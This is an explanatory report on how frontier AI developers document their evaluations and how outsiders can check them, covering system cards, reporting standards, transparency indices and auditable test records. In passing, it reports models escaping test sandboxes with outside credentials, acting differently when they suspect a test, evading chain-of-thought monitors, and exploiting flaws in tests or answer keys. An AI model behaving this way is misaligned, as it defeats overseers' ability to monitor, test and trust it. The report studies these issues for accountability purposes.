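# Evidence about Frontier AI Evaluations: What Developers Show Regulators and Customers, and How It Can Be Checked

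## What an evaluation claim is and who relies on it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test those models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons, for misbehaviour such as lying, and for ordinary performance. They publish part of what they find. Regulators, business customers and the public rely on the published results, mostly without having seen the tests. How far they can safely rely on them depends on what the developer records, what it shares, and what outsiders can check.

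In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its large language model Claude Opus 5.5 made an evaluation claim about whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. It reported that internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", meaning that AI had not caused a lasting doubling of the company's speed of development, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. The degree of acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a specified level, and crossing it brings further obligations.

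Before believing this claim, a regulator would need to know what the internal measures were, which models they covered, how Anthropic separated AI's contribution from that of extra staff or computing power, and who the external testers were. The sentence includes none of this information. A corporate customer probably cares more about a performance figure, and would similarly need to know which version of the model produced the figure, with what tools, and whether that version is the one on sale.

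### The vocabulary

An evaluation is a test of an AI model or system, with defined tasks, conditions and scoring. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, for example, a model has to find 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

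A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers training data, internal use of the models, their biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and safeguards. Some developers say "model card" or "model report" instead, and these terms are not strictly defined. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) proposes stricter definitions, in which a model card covers the model alone, a system card covers the whole product with its filters and tools, and an evaluation report covers a single test and its evidence. Anthropic's cards combine all three and add the reasons for the release decision.

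A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A threshold is a capability level that triggers safeguards under such a framework. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and its higher CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

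How testers run a test can change its result a good deal. Elicitation is their effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. For example, when Anthropic measured how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, it used a variant with reduced safety training, which is less likely to refuse. A harness is the software around the model during a test, which gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Anthropic used Claude Code, its programming product, as a harness when it tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent, acting by itself over many steps.

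A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and it can differ from the released version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi quotes an acknowledgement that this early version was stronger at AI research than the released one.

### From the test run to the decision

A test run produces an evaluation record, which contains the model version, prompts, settings, transcripts of what the model did, and scores, along with the runs that failed or that the testers excluded. From the record, the developer's staff write a summary characterisation, a short statement such as a score or "no significant uplift". A decision then rests on the summary. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's biological tests ended in the judgement about CB-1 and CB-2, and the company released the model with the same expanded biological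 safeguards it had applied to two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Each step leaves out detail, and most people who rely on the result see only the final, least detailed version.

| | Test run | Record | Summary | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Carry it out | Hold all of it | Write it | Release and safeguards |
| Evaluator working under an agreement | Carries out its own tests | Keeps its own; sees what the developer shares of the rest | Reads the public version, sometimes a private one | Advises |
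| Regulator | Absent, unless a government institute tests the model | Sees what law or agreement obtains | Reads the public version, sometimes more | Whether to act |
| Customer | Absent | Sees what the supplier offers | Reads the public version | Whether to buy, and for what use |
| Public | Absent | Absent | Reads the public version | None |

The evaluator's position varies the most. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviews with Anthropic researchers, and a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report. Readers of the published text see much less, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended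 on the missing material, but it could not show them that material.

Government bodies sometimes test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and a firm called Frontier Design. A government that runs its own tests has a record of those tests, but not necessarily of the developer's.

The product a customer buys can also differ from the one that was tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two products as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but its filters block high-risk security work such as writing exploits and send those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The 89.6% score on known vulnerabilities is for Mythos, so a company that buys Fable cannot assume that it will perform as well. The score Anthropic gives for comparison,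 81.3% for Opus 5.5, came from a run with that model's safeguards switched off.

### Four questions that one sentence can blur

Anthropic repeated its claim about acceleration in November, in the card for Mythos 5.2. As Zvi quotes it, the company believed that internal use of the model did not speed up its overall AI research "by a factor of 2". Anyone who accepts that claim also accepts that the developer ran the test as described, that the test was a good one, that the result supports the conclusion, and that the developer left nothing out.

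Whether a test ran as described is a question of fact, and developers sometimes get it wrong. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the conditions of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". (Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, so the limit governs how long it can work on a problem.) Within two days of publishing its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 achieved its best result on one benchmark, from "max effort" to "high effort". Both errors were small, and Anthropic listed them in its change logs, but a reader without the test record probably could not have caught the first one.

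A test can run exactly as described and still measure the wrong thing. Research speed has no natural unit, so results depend heavily on the measure chosen. METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Yet staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These figures measure different things, so both may be honest. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised the same problem about an earlier card, which reported a fourfold "productivity uplift" without making clear what the term meant or how far Anthropic stood behind the figure.

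Tests of misbehaviour can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. Some of that drop could come from the new model recognising the test. Anthropic found that it voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and the company concedes that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

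An evaluation claim also depends on the step from result to conclusion. Zvi cites an estimate from the Mythos 5.2 card that progress was running at 1.88 times its former rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 refits of the trend were at two or more. He argues that Anthropic could not confidently deny a doubling on those numbers. The interval does include a doubling, but his argument is weaker if the trend counts acceleration from every cause. The September claim concerned only the part attributable to AI, and METR attributes most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI.

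The wording of the threshold matters as much as the statistics here. The day after Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic stated in an update to its S-1, the registration document for a US share offering, that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on expectations about future models, since its policy applies where the company would "observe or expect" the acceleration. The card's sentence about present use could therefore be accurate and still mislead a customer about the company's position under its own policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes the same distinction. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

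Omissions are the hardest to detect, because readers have to notice what is missing. The September sentence about external testing omits the tester's name and the result. The choice of models to include can matter even more. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capability jumped once without a lasting change of pace, but that the argument fails when the chart includes unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this the completeness problem, meaning the difficulty of confirming that the developer has disclosed every relevant system, training run and internal process. Even a full record of one test cannot confirm this, because it doesn't show what other tests were run.

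### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between several terms for outside checks that people often use interchangeably. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. They use "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. In system cards, the word usually means something narrower, a structured test. "Assessment" is their general term for work that involves verification, evaluation or both.

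An audit is more demanding. In their definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. They advocate frontier AI auditing, which requires a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information, and they grade such audits by how much the auditor must still take on trust.

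Verifying Anthropic's claim about acceleration would mean recomputing the trend from the stated scores and checking whether the result is 1.88. A new evaluation would mean giving the model new research tasks. An auditor would do some of both, and would also check whether the company had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy correctly and whether the list of models was complete. The distinction matters to a customer who reads that a third party "tested" a model, because the tester may never have looked at the developer's own results.

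### The developer's knowledge and its interest

A developer knows more about its model than anyone outside the company. Its staff have the model, its training history, the transcripts and the unreleased successors, and they can repeat a test whenever they doubt the result. They also work for the company that stands to gain or lose from that result. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which a developer pursues capability, speed and market position while judging whether its own systems are too risky to release. This can put pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Financial stakes make the conflict worse, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to list on Wall Street.

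Whether a developer benefits from a high score depends on the evaluation. A high score for finding bugs helps to sell a model, whereas a high score on a weapons test may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. We might therefore expect developers to try hard to elicit the model's abilities in the first case, and worry that they will try less hard in the second. This is a reason to check results, but it is far from proof that anyone has skewed them. Developers do publish unfavourable findings. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was in some tests better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Developers acting in good faith can also make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, and to how a developer may poorly foresee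 the risks its systems pose to the outside world.

Some of the record should stay confidential whatever the developer's motives. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and a full description of a safeguard can help people break it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions to METR's report because the material was commercially sensitive and risked showing other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. Readers can't tell whether information is missing for safety, for commercial advantage, or because nobody ran the test. The AI Research Center suggests that developers could address this without revealing secrets by stating what kind of information they withheld, why, who is allowed to see it, and whether the evaluation took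 place.

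## What developers publish about their evaluations

Developers publish many test results, but they often omit details that readers need to interpret or repeat the tests. From public documents alone, a careful reader can sometimes judge whether a test was good and whether its result supports the developer's conclusion, but can rarely confirm that the developer ran the test as described and left nothing out.

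### The public documents

Developers describe their evaluations in launch benchmark tables, system cards, risk reports and safety cases. Some of these documents also contain short summaries of tests by outside evaluators. Readers can learn more from some of these documents than from others.

| Document | Did the test run as described? | Was it a good test? | Does the result support the conclusion? | Is anything missing? |
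|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch benchmark table | Cannot tell | Only if the benchmark is public | Rarely, as it gives little reasoning | Cannot tell |
| System card | Gives the developer's account | Often in part | Often in part | Cannot tell |
| Risk report | Gives the developer's account | In part | Yes, if it sets out the evidence | Only in part |
| Safety case | Gives the developer's account | Yes, if it defends the choice of tests | Yes, if it sets out the evidence | Only in part |
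| Outside evaluator's summary | Only for the evaluator's own tests | In part | In part | Cannot tell |

A launch benchmark table lists a new model's scores on standard tests, often beside those of older models or competitors. Nearly all developers publish such scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose and found that 12 published capability results for their main model. The exception was Midjourney, which makes image models.

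Such a table usually includes little about how the developer got the scores, and sometimes even the benchmark's name is ambiguous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 on "MATH", a family of mathematics tests. That score is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500, within a collection of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Another model's "MATH" score could come from a different part or version, and the two scores would then not be comparable.

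Developers can also choose comparisons that make a new model look better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that some companies tested several variants of a model to fit particular benchmarks, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. A reader who sees only a table of results can't detect the first practice, and would have to look up the competitor's latest results to detect the second.

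A system card, such as OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 or Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5, has much more detail. Google calls its documents model cards, and its 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included six tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A good card lets the reader judge whether a test is relevant to the danger and whether the score supports the conclusion. But the developer writes the card, and outsiders may be unable to detect a mistake in it, as with the token limit that Anthropic corrected in its card for Opus 4.8.

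A risk report assesses a developer's overall position at a given date, whereas a system card accompanies one launch. A risk report can therefore cover unreleased models that no system card describes yet, and it can also use several kinds of evidence to explain a judgement. The public may still see less of this evidence than outside reviewers do, as with Anthropic's August report.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Suppose a developer claims its model cannot help a novice make a known pathogen. The safety case would break this into smaller claims, for example that the tests cover the hardest steps and that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's ability, and would give evidence for each. A reader who doubts one test can then see which part of the argument depends on it. However, the developer chooses which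 evidence to include.

Summaries of outside tests range from a named evaluator's findings to a single sentence, as in the Opus 5.5 card. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed which outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risk, while Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not. A summary is more useful when the evaluator also publishes its own report, because readers can compare the two.

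### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") to specify what developers should report about each test in a system card. They come from organisations including the research institute GovAI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and METR, and they consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups.

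| Group | Number of criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, an example question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of questions, the origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers and how reliably |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the techniques used to bring out ability |
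| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored on the test, or why a human comparison was unsuitable and what replaced it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, expected near-term progress, time allowed for interpretation, notable disagreements |

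A grader gives each criterion 1 point if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly satisfies it, and 0 if it does not. Each criterion has a stated minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. For example, on the criterion about whether a test can rule out a capability, a report earns partial credit if it states whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, the report must also give the score ranges that would indicate this, justify them briefly, and say whether the developer set them before or after running the test.

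McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a hypothetical laboratory troubleshooting test on which novices with a science degree score 60%. The developer in the example treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability, because the multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence of that ability and leads to further testing. With this information, a reader can interpret a score of 55% or 65% and knows that the developer did not change the threshold after seeing the result.

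Graders apply the first five groups of criteria to each test separately, and the last group once to the whole report. Some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as the questions about human graders, which don't apply if a model graded the answers. Details count only if they are in the system card itself. If a benchmark's creators published human scores in their own paper but the developer's card omits them, the developer gets no credit for them. This rule is meant to let readers find the evidence in one place, but it also means a card can score low even when the missing information exists elsewhere.

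STREAM began with chemical and biological tests partly because experts in national security and law enforcement know this kind of misuse well, and because there is more agreement about capability thresholds in this area than in many others. Version 1 covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It isn't sufficient for red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, or for uplift studies, which compare how well people perform with and without the model's help. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the scope is narrow partly because their team had limited time, and expect that extending the standard to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward.

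STREAM measures the quality of a developer's reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could earn full marks for a badly flawed evaluation if it disclosed enough for outsiders to see the flaws, or lose marks for describing an excellent one poorly. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using STREAM scores to judge whether a model is safe. The same caution applies to Evaluation Cards and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which also measure disclosure.

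### How three system cards from 2025 compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the model cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers published these cards between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. The researchers chose cards that were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no card for their flagship model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

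Two of the researchers independently assessed most of the tests, and all three then settled disagreements. For Gemini, only one researcher made the first assessment. The researchers also sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered objections. These steps reduce the risk of careless scoring, but all three had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that other reasonable graders could reach different judgements.

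The results varied between companies and between tests in the same card. These are the counts that Reed and colleagues give for criteria that a card met at least partly:

| Model | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

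A developer can document one test well and another badly, so a single number cannot describe a whole card. For this reason, the researchers also looked for the best reporting of each item in any of the three cards. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one developer, and another eight were at best partly met. A developer could therefore have improved its card considerably by copying what its competitors already did. For instance, only Google gave confidence intervals for its virology results, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

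No card met the remaining seven criteria even partly. Reed and colleagues discuss three of them:

- None of the developers included an example question. Anthropic's card contained a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether it asked the model to recall facts or to plan a series of steps.
- None described elicitation in enough detail for readers to judge how close the result came to the model's full ability.
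- None explained concretely what combination of results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but did not say how these would combine into a higher or lower judgement of risk.

An omission can change how a reader interprets a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's six scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was better but gave little indication of how dangerous it was. When the researchers added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test, but it is still more worrying than Google's chart alone.

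For the o3 card, OpenAI used a version of the same virology test in which the model chose one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the card could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, but the easier format may not have shown the improvement. There is little reason to think OpenAI was concealing anything, since it disclosed the format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

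These three cards are old and cover only one area of risk, so their scores don't show how well cards published in late 2026 would do. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Evaluation Cards and the missing settings

Reuel and colleagues looked at a much larger body of results in less depth. Their system, released in June 2026, combines information about benchmarks, models and individual test runs in one searchable database. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, according to the abstract, or 101,955 results, according to the body of the paper. The results came from 30 organisations. The project is separate from EvalCards, a similarly named reporting format by Dhar and colleagues that has no database of results.

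For each result, Evaluation Cards shows whether the record includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It also shows how completely each benchmark is documented, but it assigns no grades or rankings.

The first of these checks depends on a few fields in the record of each test. Every record should contain the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each token is, and the maximum number of tokens the model may produce. For tests of agents, it should also contain the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Changing any of these can change the score. These fields are only a minimum, and a full evaluation record would contain much more, including the hardware and the random seed (the starting number that makes a random process repeatable).

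Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring measure, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimum required fields. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the entries for agent tests included the plan or the limits.

They also compared developers with third parties on 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results. On average, developers' records had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for third parties' records.

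The 180 pairs may not be typical. They are less than 0.4% of the 49,865 in the database, and they are the ones that happened to have results from both sides. The database also overrepresents English-language benchmarks and very large models.

How the results reached the database may matter even more. Some came from standard testing software, some from leaderboards and some from volunteers. Testing software can record settings automatically, but a score copied from a launch announcement may lack them. A developer could therefore have stated the temperature in its system card and still have an empty field in the database. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. They are probably right, but we still don't know how many settings a search of the system cards would find. The 0.0% figure is good evidence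 that developers' scores circulate without their settings, but much weaker evidence that developers never publish those settings, and no evidence that their tests were worse.

Documentation for the median benchmark was only 10.7% complete when measured against a list of 28 fields. Many of those fields come from a tool that automatically writes descriptions of benchmarks, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description. The median is therefore low partly because the tool had not yet described most of the benchmarks.

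A developer's score can seldom be compared with one from another source, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs in the database. Where several parties had reported results, 7.2% of pairs differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues use. In a narrower set of 181 cases in which several organisations reported the same measure, 94 exceeded that threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. Results from developers alone were more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Independent scores are therefore scarcer for agent tests, where the harness and the limits on the run can also make scores differ.

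### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that people use to build many products. It scores each company rather than individual test reports. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover the resources used to build the company's main model, the model itself, and its use after release. Only a minority of them concern evaluations, so a company's total score is a poor guide to how well it reports its tests.

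The most recent edition came out in December 2025, and Wan and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. It covers models current in May 2025, including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4, Grok 3 and OpenAI's o3. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

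Wan and colleagues describe this as a deterioration in transparency, but the index also changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Several also became stricter. A company could once earn a point with a broad description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised in the later stages of training. To show that others can reproduce an evaluation, it now has to publish the code and prompts. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

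The list of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the scores of the four newcomers as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The other nine companies, which also took part in 2024, averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the apparent 17-point fall. Even 49 is not directly comparable with the 2024 average of 58, which included five companies that the 2025 edition does not cover.

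The way the researchers collected information may also have lowered some scores. In 2024, every company scored submitted its own report, and these reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit one, down from 74%. The researchers had to use public sources for Anthropic and Mistral, which had both submitted reports the year before. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five.

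Changes in method do not fully explain the fall from 58 to 40. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the returning companies, Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while those of IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, improved significantly. Some companies did become less open, but the overall fall overstates how much disclosure declined across the industry.

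Although 12 of the 13 companies published capability results, only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. None of the 13 disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data. A model may reproduce memorized answers to questions that were in its training data, so without this information, readers can't tell how much of a high score reflects ability.

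Companies disclosed less about risks than about capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM published a risk evaluation that others could reproduce. Three companies published tests of how well their safeguards worked, but none published enough information for others to repeat them. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

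Business customers may be able to change these incentives. They take on some of a model's risk when they build it into their products, so they have reason to ask for evidence. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Amazon does too but scored only 39, so selling to businesses does not guarantee openness. One company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that serve businesses.

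### The case against fuller publication

Publishing more about evaluations has drawbacks, the most serious of which is misuse. A detailed biological test could contain a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, or draw attention to a step that an attacker had overlooked. A description of how testers brought out a model's full ability could also help someone get around its safeguards.

Publishing test questions can also ruin the test. If the questions end up in the training data of later models, those models may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. A developer that keeps its questions private may therefore get more trustworthy results, but those results are harder for others to check.

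Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, as with the redactions to METR's report. A developer that has paid for an expensive set of test questions may not want to give it away. Reporting also takes up safety teams' time as they work towards a launch date. Developers can also argue that they already share more with certain outsiders, such as government AI safety institutes, or in confidential filings. Reed and colleagues reply that the science of evaluation is young and teams sometimes test under severe time pressure, so a wider pool of experts could find mistakes that a few reviewers miss.

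One way STREAM deals with sensitive information is redaction. A developer can publish an example question with the pathogen, genes and laboratory steps blacked out, and readers can still see what kind of answer the test requires and how much detail a good answer contains. Publishing one question also reveals far less of a private test than publishing the full set would.

The second is attestation. A developer loses no marks for leaving a sensitive detail out of its system card if it gives the detail to an independent third party, such as an AI safety institute, and the card includes that party's statement about it. For example, an institute could confirm, without revealing the prompts, that the elicitation followed good practice. Readers still can't examine the prompts, but they can rely on someone other than the developer who has. This is an improvement only if the third party is competent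 and independent, and states what it checked.

These arguments justify some of the gaps better than others. Developers have good reasons to redact the steps of a weapons protocol, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the number of questions in a test, or expert scores that the benchmark's creators have already published. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to add little work beyond what a rigorous evaluation already involves. When they wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of the criteria.

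Companies also apply the security argument unevenly. Eight of the 13 in the transparency index described how they protect their models from theft, though one might expect them to be especially guarded about this. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

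## What a summary leaves out of the evaluation record

A summary that gives a score without the test conditions also makes a later change in the score hard to interpret. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's September launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The model's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%.

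OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, harness and test run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of the models people could use. This is plausible, and some of the changes favoured a competitor. But outsiders could not check it, because the system card contained almost nothing about the hallucination test. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the card omitted even the number of test items.

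### What an auditable record contains

A record is auditable if a competent outsider could use it to reconstruct the result without asking the developer. Such a record must contain more than the few basic settings that Reuel and colleagues looked for in their database.

| Item | What the record should contain | False impression if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version of the model, and how it differs from the released one | The score belongs to the product on sale |
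| Safeguards | Which filters and refusal training were active | The model lacks an ability, when it merely refused to use it |
| Prompts | The full instructions, including any hidden from the user | The model is incapable or badly behaved, when the instructions were poor |
| Harness | Tools, memory, and limits on time and tokens | One model is better than another, when it only had better software |
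| Sampling settings | Temperature, token limit, reasoning effort | The model's best setting is its usual one |
| Number of attempts | Attempts at each task, and whether the score is the average or the best | A rare success is routine, or a few failures prove inability |
| Transcripts | Everything the model wrote and did, in every run | The model solved a task, when it found the answer key |
| Grading | The rules, who or what applied them, and the errors found on checking | A grader's mistakes are the model's behaviour |
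| Excluded runs | Every run that testers dropped, restarted or re-scored, with the reason | A selection of runs is the complete set |
| Dates | When each run took place, and when testers set or changed the rules | The testers chose the pass mark before they saw the results |
| Decisions | Who chose the tests, the exclusions and the wording of the conclusion | A disputed judgement is a plain measurement |

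Excluded runs are a normal part of testing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes giving a model six independent runs at each software task, about 1,000 runs in all. METR sometimes has to restart runs because the testing software breaks or a task needs repair. It then searches for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding whether to change their scores. These steps are sensible, but someone who wanted a particular result could apply them selectively. A list of the affected runs, with reasons, lets a reader check whether that happened.

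Grading errors have to be checked separately because extra runs do not remove them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a language model that counts another model's refusals. If the grader consistently mistakes one kind of answer for a refusal, the count will be too high however many answers it grades. A person has to check a sample of the grades, and the record should include how many mistakes that person found.

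Reasoning effort, the setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers, can also make a score misleading. OpenAI's announcement first listed an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 5.5% on a hacking test, then raised the score to 11.5%. The higher score used a reasoning effort that customers could not buy, and OpenAI told Forlini it was considering going back to the lower one. The page had a general disclaimer that scores were "the maximum at any effort", but readers would have needed the effort level for each score to spot the problem.

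Developers also need to save records when they run a test, because they may be unable to repeat it later. When METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the results of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can recalculate its estimates even for models that are no longer available.

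The record of who decided what is probably the hardest to obtain. At OpenAI, different research teams calculate different scores and pass them to a central team for publication, according to Forlini, so even an employee may not know why a figure changed. Testers can make some decisions visible by registering their plan before they start. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to such a plan, and that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, suggested a less demanding practice to Forlini, in which developers that revise a published score also report what they changed about the test.

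Even a complete record could be false, and a later section covers technical ways to make it tamper-proof.

### What 20 failures can establish

Suppose testers give a model the same hacking task 20 times and it fails every time. The developer could report that "the model could not do the task". But a model that sometimes succeeds can also fail 20 times in a row. If it has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate:

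*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

The 20 failures are therefore fairly good evidence that the model succeeds less than 13.9% of the time. They are weak evidence against a rate of, say, 5%, because a model with that success rate would fail all 20 attempts about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

A 5% success rate may be enough for someone who can keep trying, because the probability of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The table applies both calculations to tests of different sizes.

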